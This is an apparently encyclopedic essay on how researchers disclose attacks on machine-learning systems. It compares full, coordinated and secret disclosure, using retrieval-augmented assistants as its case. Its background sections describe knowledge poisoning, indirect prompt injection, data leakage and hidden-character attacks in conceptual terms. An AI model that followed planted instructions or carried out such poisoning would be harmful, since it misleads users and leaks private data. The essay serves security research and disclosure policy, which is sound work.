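# Publishing attacks on machine-learning systems: full publication, coordinated disclosure and secrecy, with attacks on retrieval-augmented language systems as the test case

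## Background: vulnerability disclosure and attacks on retrieval-augmented systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Researchers in the field regularly find vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use to break a security goal such as confidentiality (private data stays private) or integrity (data and outputs stay correct). Anyone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

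Suppose a company's staff use an AI assistant that answers questions by looking things up in the company's shared files. A researcher discovers that a single planted document, saved in the right folder, controls what the assistant tells everyone else on a chosen subject. The researcher could report this to the company, to the firm that sold it the assistant, or to the developer of the underlying language model. The researcher could also post the whole method online the same evening, or tell no one. A full write-up would let other companies check their own assistants, but it would also show attackers how to misuse them. Security researchers use the term "dual use" for knowledge that helps both defenders and attackers.

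The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. According to its 2017 *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw first decides whether to act at all, and may have good reasons not to, such as being busy, the code belonging to someone else or the product having reached the end of its life. A finder who does act repeatedly asks what to do with the knowledge and who else needs to know what and when, until there is nothing left to do and nobody else to tell. People in the field disagree strongly about the answers. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, they tend to differ over when to release a report, how much detail to include and who should receive it.

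### Three disclosure practices

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability without first giving the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the product) time to fix it. The publication usually includes a proof of concept, a working example of the attack. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, the finder may not contact the vendor at all, or may do so at about the time of publication. Full disclosure is meant to help customers see how serious the problem is, protect themselves and press the vendor for a fix, and to help other researchers reproduce the result. Some vendors also use full disclosure for their own products. Many open-source projects, for example, handle their security bugs in public so that more people review the fix.

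Coordinated disclosure means reporting the vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing.

CERT/CC distinguishes several ways of withholding information about a vulnerability. In the strictest, no outsiders learn of the flaw, sometimes because a non-disclosure agreement forbids it. Vendors may want this to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders want it because they hope no attacker will discover the same flaw. A vendor can also fix the flaw and tell only its customers, which works if it can reach all of them but fails for widely deployed or open-source software. The least restrictive option is limited disclosure, in which the public learns that the flaw exists and how to guard against it, but does not get the proof of concept or other technical details. CERT/CC adds that data on the results of telling nobody are hard to find because the flaws are,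 by definition, hidden. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret was kept or quietly leaked.

When to publish and how much detail to include are separate choices. A researcher can warn the vendor months ahead and then publish everything, or give no warning and publish only a vague description. Limited disclosure therefore overlaps with coordinated disclosure, and someone who asks a researcher to "disclose carefully" may mean either a later date or a less detailed paper.

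### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the work among five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter notifies the vendor, though these are usually the same person. The vendor makes the repair, and the deployer, who runs the product, has to install it. A coordinator may relay messages between them, which helps when there are many vendors or when the reporter and the vendor are in dispute. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a cloud provider is often both vendor and deployer.

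*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a recent official account of the steps of coordinated disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It is for software makers and online services.

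The process starts with a report. A vendor that follows the advice will already have published a policy stating where to send reports, which systems outsiders may test, and that it will not take good-faith researchers to court. It may also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within a stated scope. A good report contains a summary, a minimal proof of concept, and an assessment of the likely harm. CISA suggests that vendors prohibit testers from, among other things, making changes to the system. This is an immediate problem for the researcher with the planted document, because adding a document to a company's live files changes the system. The researcher could avoid the problem by using a test copy, if one is available.

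The vendor then triages the report by acknowledging it, checking whether the flaw is real, and ranking it against other pending work. CISA suggests acknowledging the report within two or three business days, and warns vendors not to assume during triage that customers have already turned on the recommended protections.

Then the vendor works on a fix. In ordinary software this is usually a patch, an update that removes the faulty code. Where no patch is possible, the vendor may offer a mitigation, such as a changed setting, which makes an attack harder or less harmful but may not remove its cause. CISA advises vendors to show the patch or mitigation to the researcher, who can check that it works, and to look for other flaws of the same class. Checking a mitigation properly requires an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence, because replaying the original attack only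 shows that the defence stops that attack.

Meanwhile, those who know of the vulnerability agree to keep it private for a period called an embargo. Many finders set a disclosure deadline at the outset and plan to publish a fixed time after their report. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, if the vendor never answers or the two sides cannot agree on a timetable, the reporter may publish when the time first proposed runs out. An embargo can fail if someone else finds the flaw independently, which is why CISA doubts that a long embargo necessarily reduces risk. It can also fail through a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional participant. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to publish earlier.

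The vendor also prepares an advisory, a notice telling customers what is wrong and what to do. The flaw gets an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. An advisory that follows CISA's model lists the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any sign that attackers have exploited the flaw, the available remedies and, if the researcher agrees, the researcher's name. CISA asks vendors to avoid silent fixes, which repair a flaw without disclosing it. Customers are much less likely to install an update if they don't know that it fixes a vulnerability.

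The researcher's last step is publication, when the advisory, the CVE record and any blog post or paper come out on a date agreed with the vendor. Deployers still have work to do. The operator of an online service can often fix a flaw for nearly all customers at once, while CERT/CC points out that a flaw in a household device may require replacing the device, if it is fixed at all.

This sequence assumes that some vendor is the right party to make the repair, and CERT/CC has seen that assumption fail in machine learning. It once issued a notice that classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) can be deliberately fooled if their developers trained them by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model bit by bit to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had no obvious vendor to contact. The people who defined gradient descent had not deployed anything, and a new paper from them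 would not have repaired any product. The developers who had deployed such classifiers were too many to identify, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a product contains one.

Many people still call coordinated disclosure by its older name, responsible disclosure. CERT/CC treats the two names as synonyms but considers "responsible" too vague, and complains that it shifts attention from dealing with the flaw to judging who is good or bad. Vendors use the word to criticize finders who publish before a patch exists, and finders use it to criticize vendors who take too long to make one. The name also prejudges the debate, because calling it "responsible" to wait for the vendor implies that publishing sooner is irresponsible. CISA uses "coordinated" in the title of its guide but still writes at one point that intermediaries can "ensure responsible disclosure".

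### Kerckhoffs's principle and two kinds of obscurity

Arguments about secrecy in security often go back to a rule about ciphers. In an 1883 article, *La cryptographie militaire*, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Some are dated, such as the requirement that the cipher suit the telegraph, but the second still applies. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives it in English: the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing ...". Cryptographers now state Kerckhoffs's principle as the rule that a cipher's security should depend entirely on its key, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

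The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same idea a formal assumption in 1949. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* describes a cipher as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$, each with a probability $p_i$ that the sender will choose it. The key selects one transformation, $T_i$, which the sender uses to turn the message $M$ into the cryptogram $E = T_i M$. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, and lacks only the value of $i$. This assumption is known in short form as Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system."

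Shannon expected readers to find it unrealistic to assume that the enemy knows the system. He replied that if the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, one can count the choice of type as part of the key, and the same mathematics applies. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to work out the system eventually.

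The opposite policy, security through obscurity, relies on attackers not knowing how a system works or what flaws it has. According to CWE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, an entry in a public list of common software weaknesses, obscurity can be one small part of a layered defence because it makes more work for the attacker, but it becomes a significant risk when it is the main protection.

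The definition does not distinguish between hiding a system's design and hiding its known flaws, although the arguments for each differ. A company hides a design when it refuses to reveal which filters its assistant uses, while a researcher who won't reveal how a planted document gets past those filters is hiding a flaw.

A design satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle if the system stays secure even when the design becomes public. Secrecy is then optional, and the remaining question is whether publication would bring any benefit. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, insists that the principle has no bearing on this second decision. Schneier argues that publishing a design is useful when a community is able and willing to examine it, and when other people on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from the mistakes. Ciphers meet both conditions, but missile guidance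 fails the second, so Schneier would keep missile guidance designs secret.

A system with a known flaw fails Kerckhoffs's test if anyone who learns of the flaw can do damage. That is a fair criticism of the system, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to publish. Neither publication nor silence repairs the flaw, so the decision depends on how soon a repair can arrive and whether an attacker will find the flaw first or already has. *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) gives an example from the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses. Attackers can know of a hidden problem long before most defenders do, and in that case the defenders' ignorance probably delayed better protection. Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that secrets should be few and easy to replace. By that standard a flaw is about the worst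 secret to depend on, because a lost key can be replaced the same day, while a flaw stays usable until somebody repairs it.

An embargo relies on obscurity only for a limited time. Kerckhoffs was advising designers, so his principle is not an argument against a researcher merely for waiting to publish. It has more force against a vendor that leaves the flaw in place and counts on nobody ever finding it.

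### How a retrieval-augmented assistant works

The company assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents from a store when someone asks a question, and a language model answers from them. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training. RAG lets the company update the assistant by editing a file and lets staff trace an answer to its source.

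Suppose an employee types: "I'm locked out of my account. Whom do I ring?"

1. The document store holds the company's help pages, policies, meeting notes and whatever else staff have saved. Software has already cut each file into short passages and computed an embedding for every passage, which is a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
2. The retriever computes an embedding for the question and picks the few passages whose numbers lie closest. One of them comes from an IT page and gives the help desk's extension as 4410.
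3. The application, the program that ties the parts together, pastes those passages, the question and the company's standing instructions into one long text, the prompt.
4. The language model reads the prompt and writes a reply.
5. The employee sees the displayed answer, "Ring the help desk on extension 4410", perhaps with a link to the IT page.

A different organisation may be responsible for each part. The language model receives only the few passages that the retriever picked from the store, and it cannot independently verify whether the IT department wrote them.

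### Where the attacks enter

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 135 works on the security of such systems, first made public between May 2020 and April 2026. In their account, the central problem is that an attacker can succeed by controlling what the system retrieves, without altering the model or the user's prompt.

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker places false or manipulative documents in the document store so that the system retrieves them and answers wrongly. In the example, the attacker plants a page announcing that the help desk has moved to a new outside number. The assistant gives that number to the next locked-out employee, who then reads a password to a stranger. For the attack to work, the retriever has to pick the false page and the model has to follow it over the genuine one. The PoisonedRAG attack is designed to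 achieve both. Xu and colleagues report a 97% success rate for it on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, with five planted passages for each question.

That figure assumes an attacker who knows the question in advance and can write to the store. If only three people in IT can edit the help pages, an outsider cannot carry out the attack, but anyone can publish text that an assistant might retrieve from the open web. Attackers now have less need to know the exact question, because Topic-FlipRAG, another attack in the survey, shifts the stance of answers on a whole topic, whatever users ask about it. Other planted texts make the assistant refuse to answer, which damages availability, the security goal that a system should work when people need it.

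Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a language model will later read, so that it acts on them. The attacker plants an ordinary-looking document containing a command, using the same route as poisoning. The attack takes effect later than poisoning does, when the retrieved passage is in the prompt beside the company's own instructions and the model has to distinguish the two. The model may then give an altered answer or, if the assistant can send email or run other programs, take an action that no employee requested. BIPIA, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues describe, covers 250 attacker goals across five tasks and 25 language models.

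Research on these attacks is hard to count by type because a single document can carry both a false claim and a hidden command. Of the 64 works in their survey that mainly propose attacks, Xu and colleagues place 42 under poisoning, 16 under leakage, five under tampering with the query or the retriever, and one under the exploitation of retrieved text. They classify each attack by the first point at which the attacker acts, so they count an injection that begins with a planted document as poisoning. The last figure therefore does not mean that injection is rare.

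In a data leakage attack, the attacker asks questions to obtain text from the store that they have no right to see, without planting anything in it. If the shared files include notes on somebody's sick leave and the retriever does not check who is asking, a well-aimed question may bring them up. Some attacks establish only whether a particular document is in the store, which can itself be damaging if the store holds a clinic's patient files, for example. Others extract a chosen record, or recover as much of the store as possible through a long series of questions, each based on the previous answers.

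These attacks don't look much like ordinary bugs, and a vendor would struggle to point to a faulty line of code. When the poisoned page produced the attacker's answer, the retriever had fetched a relevant passage and the model had answered from it, which is what the company bought the assistant to do. Few defences focus on the store, where most attacks begin. Of the survey's 56 works on defence, Xu and colleagues count only four that mainly protect the store itself or trace bad answers back to it.

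### The three positions

Supporters of full publication argue that openness improves security because the details of an attack help defenders more than attackers. Supporters of coordinated disclosure agree that the details should usually be published, but only after those who can fix the flaw have had time to do so. Supporters of secrecy argue that some attacks help attackers so much more than defenders that the working details should stay private even after the vendor has been told about the flaw.

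Advocates of full publication, coordinated disclosure and secrecy disagree partly about values but largely about facts. If attackers would soon discover for themselves how to attack a retrieval system by planting documents in it, a researcher's silence protects the company for a few weeks at best. An embargo makes sense only if someone can use the time, and with a retrieval system it is unclear who could, or whether the firms concerned act on reports. Researchers often publish a mitigation along with an attack, and how far this offsets the risk depends on whether the mitigation still works once attackers have read the paper.

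## The case for publishing attacks in full

The argument for full publication developed in disputes over ordinary software. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing vulnerabilities "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves, as Schneier (2001) reports in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Schneier's essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007) argues against the same view, and supporters of full publication still rely on most of its points.

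### Pressure on vendors

Culp treats information about a flaw, rather than the flaw itself, as the main danger. According to Schneier, that makes sense only if hackers cannot find the flaw themselves and software companies will spend money fixing flaws that nobody has heard of. Schneier thinks both assumptions are false, and spends most of the essay on the companies. A flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software rather than the firm that sold it, a kind of harm economists call an externality. The firm therefore has reason to treat the flaw as a publicity problem, and users have to make the publicity worse to get a patch.

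As evidence, Schneier recounts that researchers used to report flaws privately to vendors, who ignored them and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers later announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical" until a hacker wrote a working exploit, and then quickly released a patch. Vendors started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers published complete details. If this account is right, it counts against limited disclosure as well as secrecy, because vendors found vague warnings easy to deny.

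Schneier accepts giving vendors a head start and calls it normal procedure. But the head start works because the vendor knows that publication is coming, so a researcher who will wait as long as the vendor likes removes the pressure to hurry.

Users also benefit from knowing about attacks because they can take precautions themselves. The company with the AI assistant could immediately restrict who edits its help pages, without waiting for any vendor, but it has no reason to do so until it learns about planted documents.

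Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the SecurityFocus database to study how disclosure affects the time a vendor takes to release a patch. They found that disclosure makes a vendor that has not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If, for example, the chance were a steady 1% a day, half of all flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days.

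So vendors respond faster to vulnerabilities that are public. The result does not show that they need working attack code to do so, because "disclosure" here means publishing information about the vulnerability, which an advisory without code also does.

Schneier notes in *Debating Full Disclosure* that CSOonline ran the 2007 essay beside a piece by Marcus Ranum, a veteran firewall developer who opposed the whole practice. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Ranum (2007) asks what more than ten years of disclosure have achieved. He grants that Microsoft, Oracle and others have spent huge sums on security, but sees a rate of new vulnerabilities that is "pretty much a constant", a grey market in exploits, and a lot of free advertising for security firms.

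Ranum and Schneier are partly talking about different things, since vendors can patch known flaws faster and still write new ones at the old rate. The older paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no good data on whether embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, and some anecdotes suggesting that it doesn't. The pressure argument is therefore fairly strong for getting a particular flaw patched, but much weaker for improving software in general.

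### Security by transparency

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what people who work on AI can learn from the long debate about openness in computer security. They call the modern approach "security by transparency" but concede, as Schneier's essay does not, that hiding a design makes more work for an attacker. A firm that has taken every known precaution may gain a little more protection by not disclosing how its product works.

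Advocates of full publication argue that secrecy tends to give the firms that rely on it a false sense of security. They also argue that, over decades, secrecy has tended to weaken designs indirectly, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes and other designers cannot learn from them.

Hall and colleagues argue that a known vulnerability is a flaw in the system, not the specific attack that somebody found. A planted page will mislead a retrieval-augmented assistant whether or not anyone has published a paper about such pages, and suppressing the paper leaves the flaw for the next person to find. This is correct, but whether to publish still depends partly on how soon attackers would find the flaw unaided, which researchers have tried to estimate with game-theoretic models of obscurity.

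The better argument for full publication is that it teaches people who have never worked with the flawed system. One example is anonymization, the removal of identifying details from a dataset so that its owner can share it. Organizations posted "anonymized" census records, Netflix viewing histories and student data online. Some researchers had doubts early on, but practice changed only after others identified people in released data, including AOL's and Netflix's. Organizations now seem less willing to publish such data. Around the time of these attacks, other researchers built on earlier privacy work to introduce differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about the risk of re-identification.

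A private warning would have achieved much less. AOL could not recall data that people had already downloaded, and nobody could have listed the organisations about to make the same mistake.

Hall and colleagues still do not recommend publishing an attack immediately. They report that security researchers generally prefer a graded process in which the finder tells the vendor first, and they want an attack paper to include mitigations or some other insight as well as the attack. They also expect disclosure to be harder in AI. If a model repeats private records from its training data, the finder might owe a warning to the developer, the owner of the data or the people described in it, and these parties may want different things.

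### What an attack paper should add

On the research value of attack papers, Hall and colleagues cite Basin and Capkun, two security researchers who have published such papers themselves. They argue that because every large system has bugs, showing that a standard attack works on one more device usually teaches little, and that a stream of alarming papers makes readers worse at noticing the serious problems. But they see value in raising awareness, especially when a product is new and policymakers don't yet realise how immature the technology is.

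Basin and Capkun argue that a good attack paper teaches readers something that applies beyond the system it breaks. It may explain the cause of the weakness, such as a design error or a designer's assumption that nobody would bother to attack. It may also establish what resources the attack requires and when it works, so that readers can tell whether a lone amateur could carry it out or only a well-funded team. They consider the adversary model, the description of what an attacker can do, most important because nobody can judge a system's security without one.

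The main example in favor of full publication is a protocol that Needham and Schroeder proposed in 1978 to let two parties prove their identities to each other. The designers had assumed an attacker who could eavesdrop and forge messages. Eighteen years later, Lowe broke the protocol with an attacker who was a legitimate participant and ran two sessions at once, using messages from one in the other. After that, protocol designers had to consider insiders. Attacks on keyless cars had a similar effect. Thieves can relay the radio signal between a car and a distant key, and researchers showed that the cars detected only delays longer than several microseconds, although a relay could add less delay than that. The finding helped motivate protocols that check how far away the key is.

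By this standard, a paper reporting that yet another assistant repeats a planted page would be weak. Everyone who runs a retrieval system would benefit from a paper on how many pages an attacker needs, or on whether the attacker has to know the question in advance, which was the subject of the work on Topic-FlipRAG.

Much of this value doesn't depend on publishing a ready-to-run attack. An author can explain in prose why an attack works, what resources it needs and under what conditions it succeeds. Code matters more for checking that the result is real and for testing other systems.

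### How machine learning came to publish without warning

Researchers in adversarial machine learning mostly adopted full disclosure because academics publish everything that way, not because they had weighed Schneier's arguments against Ranum's. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at CERT/CC (2020) call this a "zero notification paradigm", meaning that the algorithm's developers and users get no warning before results are published. They consider what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers like any other vulnerability. They expect that someone will eventually find a flaw in a widely used product's algorithm and post it online overnight, and that people used to coordinated disclosure will object. They think a conflict between the two sets of norms is almost certain, but decline to predict which side will win.

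Publishing attacks in full made sense when the habit formed, because few people relied on the models being attacked. *Why I attack* (2024) is an account of those years by Nicholas Carlini, who has written many of the field's best-known attacks. When Carlini began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, almost nobody was using them for anything. Carlini and colleagues told the people whose models they had broken, partly to make sure that their own papers contained no errors, and then published. They considered a more formal process but saw little benefit in it.

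Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) reviewed security papers on language technology in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* and found that researchers often attacked small models they had trained themselves, or older models such as BERT and RoBERTa. This partly explains why none of them reported contacting a vendor. But Google and Meta still distribute official versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so researchers who attacked those models could have reported their findings to the companies.

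Academic attacks also looked unlike anything a criminal would do. According to Spring and colleagues, the most popular kind let the attacker change the input only by a tiny, strictly bounded amount, because that made the problem easier to analyse. A real attacker who can edit a file can usually change as much of it as they like. Readers could easily see such a paper as a result about classifiers rather than a warning about a product.

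It can also be unclear whom to warn. The gradient-descent notice had no obvious vendor, and finding the right vendors can be nearly as hard when the flaw is in a particular trained model. Spring and colleagues consider a printed T-shirt pattern that stops two popular object detectors from detecting the person wearing it. Anyone could download those detectors, developers had made many variants of them, and no list existed of the products that contained one. There was also no patch to wait for. As of 2020, an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model, so every product containing one would have carried an open CVE entry. An embargo would have delayed the paper and done some harm to an academic's career without producing a repair, because the affected firms were unidentified and nobody knew how to fix the flaw.

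Carlini has since turned this last reason into a rule. The finder of a flaw should give the system's builders time to fix it if they can, and otherwise publish at once, because delay lets more people come to depend on a broken system. Carlini's team gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT, because OpenAI could change the service. They saw no reason to wait before publishing an attack on Glaze, a tool that alters artists' pictures so that models cannot learn from them. Artists cannot add better protection to copies that other people have already downloaded, and more artists would have come to rely on Glaze each day the attack stayed secret.

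This reasoning does not cover one of Carlini's own cases. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a way to change other students' enrolment and kept quiet about it for four years. The flaw was simple, but the old system's builders had all left and nobody was there to repair it. Students could not stop using the system, and no other university was going to copy it, so publication would have helped only attackers. The case for publishing an unfixed flaw at once therefore depends on whether people can act on the news. They often can with a retrieval assistant, because a company that uses one can lock the shared folders or switch the assistant off, and a company about to buy one can reconsider.

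Machine-learning products now have vendors that researchers can notify, and disclosure practices vary. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The author notified none of the companies, reasoning that this kind of weakness was already public, but withheld the exact prompts, so skipping notification doesn't always go with publishing in full. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which concerns a weakness in a whole family of models, treats peer-reviewed publication as a form of "responsible disclosure", an unusual use of the term by CERT/CC's standards. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) finds that some attack papers come with open code, some follow an embargo and some explain how their authors disclosed the flaw,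 and it recommends a more uniform norm.

### The Endgame researchers' defence of releasing code

Security companies have also released attack tools. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it for fake news and phishing. A week later, researchers at the security firm Endgame explained in *Why we release our security research* why they had released material that criminals could misuse. The post now belongs to Elastic, which Endgame joined that year.

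The Endgame researchers discuss two releases. The malware evasion "gym" used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to alter malicious programs until a machine-learning detector no longer flagged them. EMBER was a dataset and a detection model that outsiders could study and attack. The researchers admit that seeing how a modern detector works can help an attacker, but point out that the gym's target only resembled commercial products, that using the method against a real one would take a lot of work, and that criminals had much easier ways past a company's defences. They had also published the best defence they knew alongside the gym. Releasing the code had a scientific purpose too, because it is harder to make a model look good with selected results when others can run it.

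The Endgame researchers defend particular releases, with conditions. They want people with no stake in publication to debate each release beforehand, and they want affected parties to get early notice. They also accept that some models should stay private. They worry more about a text generator that fools people than about the gym, because the generator exploits human perception and there will always be "unpatched" people who are new to the internet.

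*DroidBreaker* (2026) gives similar reasons for releasing code that gets malicious Android apps past machine-learning detectors, and adds a licence that forbids harmful use. The licence seems very unlikely to stop anyone who writes malware, though it may reassure a university.

### Does publication arm attackers first?

Culp and Ranum's main complaint was that publication puts users at risk, and some evidence supports them. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited vulnerabilities and found that releasing exploit code before a patch gives criminals a critical head start and does not make companies treat the fix as more urgent. This is a problem for Schneier's argument, although it concerns the early release of working exploits, not publication in general.

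One argument for full publication is that attackers already have the information, and some maintainers of open-source software now think language models have given them access to many bugs. On the oss-security mailing list, Stanley (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, describes a flood of AI-assisted reports that overwhelms private handling and causes accidental leaks. In the same thread, Tarreau (2026) writes that "Embargoes now play against security", since anyone else can find the same bug while the maintainers wait. Stanley also reports a colleague's objection that finding a bug this way is slow and expensive, so calling it trivial amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find anything.

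The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug found with AI help as public but not to post the reproducer, which is the input that triggers the bug. The kernel's maintainers have therefore accepted the case for disclosing bugs quickly but not for publishing them in full.

The better reply is that withholding attack code hurts defenders more than attackers. Lent and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong incentive to turn a vague hint into a working attack, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents and may never find time to build a test. They cite the security firm Rapid7's finding that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. An opponent of publication could cite the same figure, which does not distinguish attackers who learned of a flaw through its disclosure from those who already knew of it.

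People who build defences also need details. *XOXO* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the code AI coding assistants read as context. Its authors reported the flaw to GitHub before publishing how the attack works, arguing that nobody can design a defence against a mechanism they don't know. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends releasing a collection of jailbreak prompts partly because developers can train models to resist them. It also argues that the code for most of the attacks was already public, but this is a weaker point because a tidy collection saves attackers effort too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends judging a release by how much it reduces the effort, expertise or resources that an attack requires, and rejects complete openness as the default.

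The need for details is especially clear with retrieval systems, because each company has its own documents, retriever, model and filters. A general warning about planted documents does not tell a company whether its own assistant is safe. To find out, someone has to put a harmless test page into a copy of the document store, ask the assistant a question and check whether the answer comes from that page. A crude test page tests only for crude attacks. To learn whether its filters stop a page written to get past them, the company needs to know how to write such a page, and a researcher who withholds the method withholds that knowledge.

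## The case for telling vendors first and publishing later

Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept much of the case for publishing. They disagree with supporters of full disclosure mainly about whether researchers should publish in the first few months after finding a flaw. If the vendor can repair the flaw in that time, publishing immediately exposes users to an avoidable risk.

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher delays publication to give the vendor a head start on attackers, and the vendor gives up control over whether the details become public. The arrangement needs a fixed publication date, because a vendor that could extend the delay indefinitely would get secrecy without giving up anything in return.

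### Project Zero's deadline

The best evidence for deadlines comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. In its policy FAQ, last updated in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

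In 2025, before the shorter deadlines of November 2026, Google Project Zero gave vendors 90 days from the report to release a patch. Since 2021 it had waited 30 days after a vendor's patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the patch. In Project Zero's own example, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, the details came out on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published anyway. A vendor that committed to a patch within the next 14 days could get a grace period, and the details then came out on day 120. Vendors got only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw.

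By 29 July 2025, Google Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch. The team added a two-week grace period in February 2015. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero counts both groups in its reported success rate of 96.9%. About one fix in eight arrived during the grace period, which suggests that many vendors plan their work around the deadline.

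Vendors have good reason to believe that Google will keep to its deadlines, because it has extended one beyond the normal rules in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days.

It is harder to say how much of this success is due to the deadline. Google Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster after seven years and that another released security updates twice as often. But it has no comparison group, and it acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Vendors may therefore have achieved some of the improvement by delaying work on other researchers' reports. A doctoral student who sets the same deadline can't count on vendors to give the report the same priority.

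Google Project Zero thinks publishing an unpatched flaw makes little short-term difference to attackers. A typical Project Zero report covers one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument is much weaker for retrieval systems. Project Zero says attackers who do use published bugs prefer the ones that need little extra work, and a planted document is just text that an attacker can copy and adapt. If a vendor missed the deadline, publishing the attack would therefore probably do more harm than in Project Zero's usual cases.

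Publishing details after a patch is easier to justify, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, and continued secrecy would mainly keep the details from defenders too busy to do the same.

In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Tim Willis, who introduced the trial, wanted to shorten what the team calls the upstream patch gap. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips include it in their phones, and with an early announcement the phone makers know to ask for it. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that announcements with no indication of severity could cause needless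 panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

### The "AI 0-day"

Computer security researchers call a vulnerability a 0-day if it is not yet public, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI researchers should adopt the custom of warning affected parties about such flaws before publishing. They did not settle the matter, but listed questions for further research.

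Several questions that Brundage and colleagues raised are still hard to answer. They asked whom a researcher should notify, how much notice to give, and what would count as a patch for an AI system. They also asked whether AI systems should be presumed vulnerable until proven secure, in which case private warnings might be unnecessary. *ADVERSA* later used similar reasoning to justify not notifying anyone about jailbreaks. But a vendor that knows its model has weaknesses in general can still learn something from a report of a particular one.

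*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that too many organizations adopt machine learning without knowing that attackers can manipulate it, and that a disclosure process would help to inform them.

### The hidden-character attacks

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who attended the Oxford workshop, helped carry out an early large test of how AI vendors respond to private reports. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, including Anderson, 2021) describes attacks that change the encoded text a language model receives without visibly changing what a person reads. An attacker can, for example, add invisible characters or replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. One such change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could make most models useless. The attacks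 worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. They also worked on search engines, which, like retrieval assistants, match a question to stored text.

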